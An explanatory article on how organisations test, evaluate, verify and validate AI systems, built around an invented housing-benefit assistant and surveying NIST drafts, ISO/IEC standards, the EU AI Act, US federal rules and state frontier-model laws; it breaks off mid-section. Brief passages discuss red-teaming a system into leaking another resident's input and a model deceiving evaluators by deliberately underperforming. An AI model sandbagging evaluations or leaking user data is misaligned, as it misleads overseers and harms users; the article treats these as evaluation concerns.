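# Testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI systems in organisations

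## What the four terms mean and who does the work

Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the work of gathering evidence on whether an AI system meets its objectives. Developers do it before releasing a system, buyers before relying on one, and outside assessors to decide whether a product conforms to a standard. Most of the vocabulary predates AI and comes from engineering and quality management. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, is a leading promoter of the term in AI governance. According to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), the evidence should address both whether a system helps people or organisations reach their goals and whether it keeps negative impacts small.

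People in AI use the four terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a July proposal for an international standard, contains a table of usable definitions. NIST took its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management, and based its definition of testing on the ISO 17000 family, which deals with checking products against standards. The wording isn't final, as NIST still listed the document as an outline a year later and in August 2026 was again asking the public what the four terms should mean.

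| Term | NIST's working definition, in brief | Place among the four |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Finding out, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria, with both the criteria and the method defined and on paper | The general term |
| Testing | Determining one or more measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure | One method of evaluation among many |
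| Verification | Ensuring that what the developers produced meets the requirements they started from, that is, the specification | Evaluation against the specification |
| Validation | Ensuring that the product meets the requirements of a specified application or intended use | Evaluation against the use |

### A city office buys an assistant

In an invented example, a city's housing office wants an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing benefit, including rent limits, income thresholds, which documents to bring and what happens when a lodger moves in. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. A vendor offers such an assistant and claims that 95% of its answers are correct.

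Evaluation is the loosest of the four terms, but in NIST's sense it still requires fixed criteria and a method. The office evaluates three vendors if it compares them on accuracy, price, languages and data protection, writes down what it wants on each, and records how it reached its ranking. The evaluation can include interviews with caseworkers and a reading of the vendors' paperwork as well as any measurement. A manager who tries the demo for an afternoon and is impressed hasn't met that requirement.

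Testing is narrower. The office or the vendor asks the assistant a fixed list of questions, compares each answer with an agreed correct one under a written scoring rule, and counts the correct answers. Someone else with the same list, settings and rule should be able to repeat the procedure. Accuracy is only one thing to test. NIST's examples include sending a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load, which would matter to a housing office on the morning after rent-increase letters go out. The vendor's 95% presumably came from some kind of test, but the office cannot repeat that test until the vendor hands over the questions and the scoring rule.

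Verification means checking a system against written requirements. Suppose the contract requires the assistant to cite the city rule behind every answer, respond within five seconds, and pass anyone who mentions an eviction notice to a caseworker. The vendor can check most of this without involving residents. A sales brochure's claim of "95% correct" can't be verified as it stands, because it doesn't specify which questions it covers or who judges the answers. The two sides can make it verifiable by writing those details into the contract.

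The contract isn't enough for validation. The office has to find out whether the assistant does the job this office needs done. According to NIST, this takes knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, and some insight into the user. Residents may write in half-sentences on a phone, mix two languages, or ask about "the letter" without saying which letter. The specification covers these cases only if somebody who knew the residents included them.

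An assistant can pass verification and fail validation, or the reverse. It can satisfy every clause of the contract and still fail the residents, perhaps because whoever drafted the contract assumed that people would name the benefit they were asking about. An assistant that takes seven seconds when the contract allowed five fails verification, though the residents may not care.

Verification and validation are goals and testing is a method, so the same kind of test can serve both, and the four terms are not stages to complete in order. If the office runs a list of questions and compares the score with the threshold in the contract, the result counts towards verification. The same kind of test counts towards validation if the office draws the questions from last year's enquiries and sets the threshold by how much a wrong answer could harm a family.

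### The model, the system and who knows what

It also matters whether the 95% score belongs to the model or to the whole system. The model is the trained network. The system is the model together with its prompts, the tools and documents it uses, its filters, the chat window and the procedures that people follow around it. The housing assistant might run on another company's general-purpose model, to which the vendor has added standing instructions, a search over the city's benefit rules and a filter for abusive language. Many errors arise outside the model, and testing the model alone would miss them. For example, the search index may still hold last year's rent limits, the filter may block a resident who quotes a threatening letter from a landlord, or the chat window may cut off the last line of an answer, which contains the deadline.

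NIST makes the same point about security. An organisation that reads "system security" as the security of the model alone will leave out the infrastructure, so its findings won't reflect the system's security. The mistake is even easier to make with accuracy, because the developer's published score for the model is readily available and nobody has yet measured how accurate this assistant is in this office.

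No single party has all the information the work requires. NIST observes that a model's developer understands the model deeply but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. End users know the requirements and the context but lack the technical insight. The housing case has two more parties between the developer and the end users. The vendor is the provider, the party that puts the system on the market. It knows the prompts, the search index and how it arrived at 95%. The office is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its own authority. It knows the benefit rules, the local exceptions, the mix of enquiries and what happens to a family that misses a deadline. The resident is often the only person who knows what they meant to ask.

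This largely settles who does what. The developer can test the model, the vendor can verify the system against the contract, and only the office can lead the validation. To do so, the office needs the vendor to disclose which model version and prompts produced the claimed figure. NIST also notes that organisations carry out TEVV for different reasons: to decide whether a product is ready for the market, to assess conformity with a standard, or to see whether it meets a specific need. A result that the vendor produced to decide on a launch date may therefore be sound but of little use to the office.

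### Why ordinary software testing falls short

The office probably already has a benefit calculator, which is ordinary software. A clerk enters an income and a rent, and the calculator returns an amount, which will be the same every time for the same input. A tester can check the code that applies the income threshold on its own (unit testing), then check that it passes the right figure to the code that applies the rent limit (integration testing), then try values just above and just below each threshold.

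Hugging Face, a company that hosts over 2 million public AI models, contrasted AI evaluation with traditional software testing in its comments on NIST's outline. It said that traditional testing verifies deterministic outputs against a specification, while AI evaluation has to deal with behaviour that is probabilistic, varies with context and can emerge unexpectedly.

NIST attributes the difficulty to complexity that begins in the components and spreads to the systems built from them. Nobody can readily analyse how a large model arrives at a given output, and its training data may be unavailable or too extensive to review. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not generally achievable for such models. The difficulty extends to whatever the vendor builds on top, because it is hard to work out how an unpredictable model will affect the parts around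 it. An assistant can fail even when its search tool and its model each work. For example, the search may return the current rule along with a superseded one, and the model may blend the two into a fluent answer that is wrong. Components that do well in one evaluation may also do worse in deployment, where people interact with them differently.

There are also too many possible situations for a housing office to test them all. Six household types, five kinds of tenancy, four sources of income, eight languages and ten ways of phrasing a question make 9,600 combinations, even without follow-up questions. Each combination should be tested several times, because the assistant can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Evaluators therefore test a sample and estimate the share of correct answers on similar questions. NIST stresses that the sample has to allow generalisation, and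 that whoever receives the result needs to understand that it is probabilistic. A vendor who reports only "95%" has neither shown that the sample allows generalisation nor explained that the figure is an estimate.

The results of any evaluation also go out of date, but NIST considers the problem especially pronounced for AI, because the environment can drift away from the statistics a model relies on and because some systems keep learning after release. Even if the housing assistant learns nothing new, the 95% result no longer applies once the city raises its rent limits, or once the developer retires the model and the vendor switches to its successor.

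Nobody knows how to measure some objectives, such as "treats residents fairly" for a housing office. NIST doubts that TEVV methods will ever fully address some heavily debated matters, including ethical behaviour. For less difficult goals, many experts borrow from psychology, anthropology and other social sciences, where researchers have long studied messy human behaviour. To assess user satisfaction, for example, an evaluator can break it down into small metrics that a program scores automatically, or survey residents about it as a whole. The metrics will probably be more consistent from one run to the next, but they will leave out some of what residents mean when they call a service good. The survey can capture more of that meaning, but it costs more and is less precise.

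### Red teaming, and whether TEVV covers everything

Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that people promote it as a cure-all when it is only a small part of a fuller set of tools. The paper traces the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners took the idea into Cold War simulations, and from the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to assess the security of classified systems. According to the paper, red teaming was always meant to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, preferably before anyone had built anything, but AI companies have narrowed it to looking for flaws in finished models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want red teams to examine the whole system, as well as the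 model, from inception to retirement. For the housing office, that would begin with asking whether it needs an AI assistant or just a better web page.

Red teaming produces examples of failure. A team might get the assistant to promise a benefit that doesn't exist, or to reveal what another resident typed. A transcript proves that such a failure is possible, but even thirty transcripts don't show how many ordinary residents will get a wrong answer. The vendor's 95% success rate on ordinary questions, in turn, doesn't show what a determined landlord could extract about a tenant.

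Free-form probing doesn't meet NIST's definition of testing either, because nobody can repeat it step by step. It can still count as evaluation if the team documents its criteria and method. A fixed set of attacks that a script runs against each new version does qualify as a test. Majumdar and colleagues think that much of what is now called red teaming could be structured and automated.

Hugging Face made a broader complaint about NIST's outline, arguing that AI evaluation is not limited to TEVV. People also compare models on benchmarks, stress-test them for safety, try to measure underlying abilities that carry over between tasks, explore without fixed expectations, and study what happens after deployment. The company wanted the standard to present TEVV as one paradigm among several.

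Part of this objection is about terminology. NIST's definition of evaluation covers both qualitative and quantitative work, so it includes benchmark comparisons and impact studies. The objection is stronger for exploration, because NIST's definition requires defined criteria, and a caseworker who tries out the assistant to see what happens has none. Yet this may be how the office discovers that the assistant gives confident advice on immigration status, which nobody had thought to check for. The office would benefit from having a few caseworkers explore the assistant before it settles the criteria, whatever it calls the exercise.

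NIST wants one vocabulary so that the vendor, the office and an auditor all mean the same thing by "verify" and can deal more simply with each other and with their suppliers. Results from AI evaluations also appear in audits and reports read by people in fields such as medical care or manufacturing, so NIST wants the terms to match usage there. It singles out "red teaming" as a term whose common uses in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields. It accepts some double meanings, such as "test data" for any inputs that a model didn't see in training, as long as people can tell the senses apart.

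Readers may misunderstand "validation" because machine-learning engineers use "validation set" for examples held back during development to tune a model. A vendor can therefore truthfully report 95% "validation accuracy" without having looked at any residents' questions, and a procurement officer who learned the word from ISO 9000 will take the figure as evidence of fitness for use. Standards bodies also don't fully agree on how to arrange the terms. ISO and IEC, the two international bodies whose committees write most global AI standards, list evaluation as one approach alongside formal methods and simulation in a draft technical specification on verifying and validating AI systems, whereas NIST puts evaluation above the other terms.

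### "SI" and "CAISSI" on American government pages

Anyone who looks up NIST's guidance in late 2026 will encounter another change in vocabulary. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in the language of federal agencies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

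On a NIST page, "SI" just means AI. This is confusing because "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The new usage covers a housing-benefit chatbot and the fingerprint matching of the late 1960s, with which NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* now begins the agency's history of "SI" evaluation. Most established titles have kept "AI", including the AI Risk Management Framework.

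NIST's centre for testing advanced models, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also has a new name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and describes the centre as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities. NIST's November notice, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), uses the new initials, but older headlines on the agency's site still use CAISI, so a search for the centre's work on testing should include both.

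## What laws and frameworks require

How much testing the housing office and its vendor must do depends on where they are, whether the assistant helps make decisions, and who built the underlying model. Several of the best-known documents aren't binding, and very few rules specify a test that a system must pass. Most rules require someone to choose criteria, test against them and keep a record, but leave the test and the pass mark to the organisation.

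### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for any organisation that builds, sells or uses AI. The framework divides risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organisation assigns responsibilities; under Map, it describes the system's setting and lists the risks; under Measure, it tests the system; and under Manage, it acts on the results.

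In the Measure function, the organisation first chooses methods and metrics, starting with the most significant risks from Map, and records any risk it can't or won't measure. It then evaluates the system for the qualities NIST groups under trustworthiness, including validity, safety, security, privacy and fairness. After that, it tracks the risks over time and checks whether its measurements work well.

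Under the framework, regular assessments should involve independent assessors, or at least internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. The organisation should document its test sets, metrics and tools, and demonstrate performance under conditions similar to those of actual use. For the housing office, this would mean testing with residents' real questions, including their typos. But the framework sets no pass mark, because each organisation decides its own tolerance for risk. An office could follow the framework in full and still launch an assistant that gets a fifth of its answers wrong, if it had decided that this error rate was tolerable and recorded why.

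In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies its AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile lists twelve risks, such as confabulation (false content presented confidently), leaks of personal data and help with making weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. One is to avoid judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal assessments, which would include a manager trying a demo for an afternoon. The profile also calls for empirically validated methods, but following it is voluntary.

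Voluntary documents can gain legal weight through contracts and legislation. A housing office buying an AI system, for example, can write a voluntary framework into the contract, which then requires the vendor to follow it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile and discovers its own violation through an internal review.

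### Zero drafts and the ISO/IEC standards

NIST's outline on TEVV is part of a project to speed up the writing of international standards. Standards bodies work by consensus among experts, which is slow, and many people with relevant knowledge never take part. NIST therefore writes a "zero draft", a proposal as complete as possible, for a standards body to use as a starting point. The agency asks for suggestions, picks a topic, publishes a concept paper, collects comments, issues a full draft, revises it over further rounds and then submits it. NIST expects the standards body to change the text afterwards.

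The project released a full public draft on documenting models and datasets in July 2026, with comments due by 16 September. Its TEVV draft was still an outline at that point, with several rounds to go before a standards body could take it up. No NIST TEVV standard exists, so a vendor's claim to comply with one is false.

NIST has left open which body will receive the draft. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the large AI developers support, urged NIST to send it to the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, which already has standards on the subject. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. One of its controls is to define and document verification and validation measures and specify criteria for using them. An organisation may omit a control if it can justify doing so.

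Outside auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, and vendors often display the certificate. It means that an auditor found a working process for deciding how to test, not that any particular product passed a test. A vendor's certificate therefore wouldn't tell the housing office where the 95% came from.

Other ISO/IEC documents deal more directly with testing. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 (2020) adapts software-testing practice to AI, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers measuring classifier performance, and the 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. The newer 42119 series, on testing AI, is being published in parts. These are mainly technical reports and specifications, which rank below full international standards, and the older ones suit systems with a small set of possible outputs. The classifier document, for example, would help someone test a program that sorts incoming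 letters into six categories, but would be much less useful for grading paragraphs of advice about lodgers.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding, and its main testing duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts and toys.

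Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. If the housing office were in Europe, an assistant that works out whether a particular resident qualifies, with a clerk relying on the answer, would probably be covered, while one that only explains the rules probably would not. A single product update from the vendor could change whether an assistant is covered.

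Article 9 contains the central testing duty. The provider must run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, and test the system to find the best measures against each risk. The tests must also establish that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider must test during development as appropriate, and always before the system goes on the market or into service. It must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider therefore has to set the thresholds before testing, but the Act doesn't specify what they should be. Separate rules allow testing in real-world conditions.

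Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Robustness includes coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data or inputs crafted to fool the model. The provider must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The 95% in the vendor's sales brochure would therefore have to appear in a document with legal consequences, along with at least the name of the metric.

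Article 17 also requires the provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for examination, testing and validation before, during and after development, including how often to carry them out. Article 10 requires test data to be relevant to the intended purpose and sufficiently representative. The Act uses "validation data" in the machine-learning sense, so the confusion over the word "validation" is also present in the law.

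Before sale, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets all these requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. The vendor of an eligibility assistant would therefore assess its own system. Biometric systems may need a notified body, an outside assessor with official authorisation, particularly if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards. AI in products goes through the assessment that already exists for the product. A national authority can later ask for the technical documentation, and breaches of a provider's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

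The office, as deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. As a public body, it must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The Act does not generally require a deployer to try out the system on its own cases before launch, which is odd because only the office could lead the validation.

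These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. It was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The delay is 16 months for Annex III uses and 12 months for Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an explainer on an independent site about the Act. The new dates are therefore 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Older copies of the Act have the wrong dates and possibly the wrong wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks every addition in green and every deletion in red.

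The European Commission proposed the delay largely because the detailed standards weren't ready. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing "harmonised standards" to turn phrases like "appropriate level of accuracy" into procedures. Once the EU has published a standard's reference, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. Without the standards, a provider has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer.

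### General-purpose models in the European Union

The model underneath the housing assistant may come under a different part of the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to run and document adversarial tests. The Act presumes that this class includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Digital Omnibus didn't suspend them. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amending law rolled back nothing already in force.

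The term "state of the art" is vague, but a code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission in July 2025, explains much of what it means. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the code to show that they meet their legal duties, while other developers have to show this in some other way. Most leading Western developers signed at least the safety and security chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

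Under Appendix 3 of that chapter, model evaluations must be sound on their own terms (internal validity), produce results that hold outside the test setting (external validity), and be reproducible by other people. Evaluators must also make a serious effort at elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do. They must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study. A team that asks a model once for help with a cyberattack, receives a refusal and reports a low risk hasn't met this standard, because an attacker would try again with better tools. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming.

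The appendix also requires evaluation teams to have relevant expertise and enough model access, computing power and time. Developers must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process or a proper search for evaluators has failed.

Developers define their own levels of unacceptable risk in their safety frameworks, and Appendix 3 governs how well they must measure their models against those levels. None of these requirements sets a score above which a developer may not release a model. Because the appendix refers to the state of the art, its requirements rise as methods improve, so a developer still using its 2025 methods in 2027 could fall short.

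### American federal agencies and the military

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for the federal government's own use of AI in memorandum M-25-21. These rules bind only federal agencies, so they wouldn't cover an American city's housing office. OMB had listed no replacement as of late June 2026.

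The testing duty applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. A use can qualify even if a human oversees the decision. The memo presumes that certain categories of use are high-impact, and an official who disagrees must explain why in writing. At a federal housing agency, a program that scores applicants would be covered even if a caseworker signed each letter, but a chatbot that explains forms probably would not be.

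Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must develop tests and a plan for reducing risks, both of which must reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world. It must also complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefit with existing procedures, using specific metrics or qualitative analysis. The memo does not specify a required accuracy level. Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they follow the minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply.

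Many agencies buy AI that they can't inspect, so OMB's memo lets them either query the service and observe the outputs, or give their test data to the vendor and receive the results. A vendor that has the test data can tune its system to it, and the memo's passage on buying AI lists a check that vendors aren't relying directly on test data to train their systems. An agency that can query the service should do that instead of sharing its test data.

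An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt from the requirements if the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The intelligence agencies are entirely exempt.

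A narrower memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers purchases of large language models. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts require compliance with two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Users must have a way to report outputs that violate these principles. GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* describes the documents vendors must provide, including scores on benchmarks for accuracy and bias. Agencies must collect these scores, but a score on a benchmark the vendor chose is weak evidence of how a model will perform in an agency's own use. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

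The US military has older and stricter rules. Federal law bars major weapons programmes from moving to full production until they have completed initial operational testing, in which typical military users operate the equipment in realistic conditions. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous verification and validation and realistic testing of autonomous weapons. Senior officials must also review some of these weapons before development and again before fielding. A December 2024 Defense Department manual deals specifically with operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

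Unlike the civilian regimes, the US military has an independent tester. The director of operational testing works outside the programme acquiring the weapon and reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. That independence depends on staff, however, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office by about half, to fewer than 50 people.

### State laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train the largest AI models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a framework that explains how it determines whether a model could cause a catastrophe, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new frontier model,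 it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of models it uses internally.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The state doesn't prescribe any test, so a company that promises little in its framework has few commitments it could violate, but one that promises more and then skips the work risks a penalty. The law also creates a public record, so readers can see when a company's framework is less detailed than its competitors'.

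New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. Illinois will also require independent audits. All of these laws concern catastrophic risks from a developer's model, so compliance with them does not assure a housing office that its assistant has the right rent limits.

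### The framework that the White House won't publish

Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up federal testing for the most advanced AI models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models meet that threshold.

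The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

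The framework was due by 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A White House official told reporters that it was complete on time, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. As of 4 August, the White House had no plans to publish the framework, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

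Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Two weeks later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government had released 132 pages of records, which he said revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused the rest of the request, citing national security among other grounds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its index of the withheld records, which total 60 pages and include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July. The text was still unpublished in early December 2026.

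Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so the government was apparently approving partners while it was still writing the rules for doing so.

Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues on behalf of Protect Democracy that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access. The index supports the claim about customers, at least during the early-access period. The claim about releases goes beyond the public evidence, because the order disclaims any power to block a release. A developer that depends on government goodwill may feel less free than the order implies, but outsiders cannot check how voluntary the arrangement is without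 seeing the framework.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who tests | When | Criterion | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Any organisation that adopts them | Throughout the system's life | The organisation's own metrics and risk tolerance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | As its own procedures provide | Its own documented criteria | No, unless a contract requires it |
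| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | Before sale or use; duties apply from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I products) | Metrics and thresholds that the provider fixes in advance | Yes |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the code | Since August 2025 | State-of-the-art methods; Appendix 3 for signatories | Yes, but signing the code is optional |
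| OMB memo M-25-21 | Federal agency | Before deploying high-impact AI | Expected real-world outcomes | Yes, with waivers |
| US military testing rules | Developers, then operational testers | Before full production or fielding | Performance in realistic conditions | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Around the release of a frontier model; New York from January 2027 | The developer's own published framework | Yes |
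| Executive Order 14409 | Federal government, with developers that take part | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Classified cyber benchmarks | No |

### Flexible frameworks or fixed tests

In most of these rows, the organisation writes the criterion itself. This is deliberate, because a framework that covers housing assistants, tumour detectors and autonomous drones can't set one test for all of them. NIST has kept specific methods outside the scope of its TEVV draft for this kind of reason, and instead offers a general way of thinking about objectives, concepts and constraints. As a result, outsiders struggle to tell good compliance from bad. Two vendors can both follow the framework even if one tests with 2,000 real questions and the other with 40 that its sales team made up.

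A fixed test, by contrast, is easy to audit. If a regulator required every benefits assistant to answer at least 475 of 500 standard questions correctly, any auditor could check compliance in an afternoon. But vendors would soon build assistants that were excellent at those 500 questions, and the test would not cover the resident who asks about "the letter". The regulator would also have to rewrite the test every time the rent limits changed.

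Industry comments on NIST's outline lean towards flexibility, with reservations. TechNet (2025), a lobby group of technology executives, praised NIST for helping practitioners design suitable techniques instead of mandating prescriptive methods. But it also asked for much more structure: adversarial testing as a core step for high-risk systems, a shared library of mathematically defined metrics, and a common scale for the severity of flaws, modelled on the one used for software vulnerabilities. It complained that people are currently told a model should be "robust" or "fair", which is of little use without an agreed way to measure either quality.

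Under TechNet's proposal, organisations would choose metrics from the library according to their context, risk tolerance and legal duties. This would help auditors, who could recompute a result from a known formula. But a vendor could still pick the metric that makes its product look best, and the proposal doesn't set a pass mark.

The Frontier Model Forum ties the amount of detail to how well people understand the system. Tests for a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, for example, are fairly straightforward to specify because its inputs and outputs are tightly limited and its risks are well known. Nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do, so the Forum wanted separate guidance for such models, based on practices that its member companies already use. Those companies would benefit from a standard that resembled their own procedures, but the distinction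 is still sound. It suggests that regulators can fix tests for narrow uses long before they can do so for general models. A housing assistant is hard to place in either group because its subject is limited but its conversations are open-ended.

The Forum also asked NIST to separate testing that helps people build and run a system from testing for conformity assessment. Much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. A development team needs to be able to change its methods as it learns, so Hugging Face's call for open-ended exploration makes good sense for the team. It makes very little sense for an assessor, who needs fixed criteria to decide whether a system conforms.

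Civil-society criticism of the White House framework focuses on secrecy. The process under Executive Order 14409 may have a fixed benchmark and threshold, but the public cannot judge it because it is classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Allen likewise wants rigorous testing of frontier models and objects to the secrecy around it. There are decent reasons to keep the test items secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train on them. It is harder to see why those reasons would justify withholding seven pages on how the voluntary process works.

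Article 9 of the AI Act is probably the most workable compromise so far. The provider chooses the metric and the threshold, so the rule can apply to very different systems, but it must choose them before testing, so an inspector can check that it did. For example, the vendor's files could show that it settled on 95% in March and ran the test in May. The vendor would still have to argue that 95% is good enough for a family facing eviction, and would need a stronger reason than the threshold looking achievable.

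## Setting the objective, the pass mark and the plan

A threshold needs a reason, which has to come from what the organisation wants the system for. The housing manager wants the assistant to be "reliable", but that is too vague to test, because two people could read the same hundred transcripts and reasonably disagree about whether it was reliable.

To make the wish testable, the office first turns it into a claim that could prove false, such as that the assistant answers residents' questions correctly at least as often as the phone line does. It then writes a requirement that specifies the conditions. The claim must hold for questions as residents type them, sent through the city's own chat window, under the rules in force that day. Next, the office chooses a measure, such as the share of 500 answers that two caseworkers mark as correct against a written key. Finally, it sets a threshold.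 If the office checks recordings of last year's calls and finds that its caseworkers gave the right answer 90% of the time, that is a better reason to require 90% than any figure in the vendor's brochure.

Each step leaves something out. The manager may also have meant that two neighbours with the same question should get the same answer, or that the assistant should keep working on the morning the rent letters arrive. These are separate claims, and each needs its own measure.

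Carro, Burnell and colleagues observe in *PREP-Eval*, a step-by-step protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations, that many evaluations start with what to measure and never state what the evaluation is for. They separate the project's purpose, such as deciding whether the office should open the assistant to the public, from its technical objectives. They also want evaluators to decide in advance how precise the result must be. If an office needs 90%, a score of 91%, give or take six points, would not show whether the assistant meets that requirement.

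### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

In August 2026 NIST published the first draft of a method for building such an evaluation, the TEVV-Athlon framework (NIST AI 200-2), and took comments until 6 October. According to ANSI's notice, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would use it to build their own evaluations rather than rely on one-size-fits-all tests. The framework has four stages. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, stresses that an organisation states its objectives before it decides what to measure.

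In the "articulate and organise" stage, evaluators state the objectives and arrange the evaluation around them. The housing office's objective is to decide whether to open the assistant to residents in March, and for which topics.

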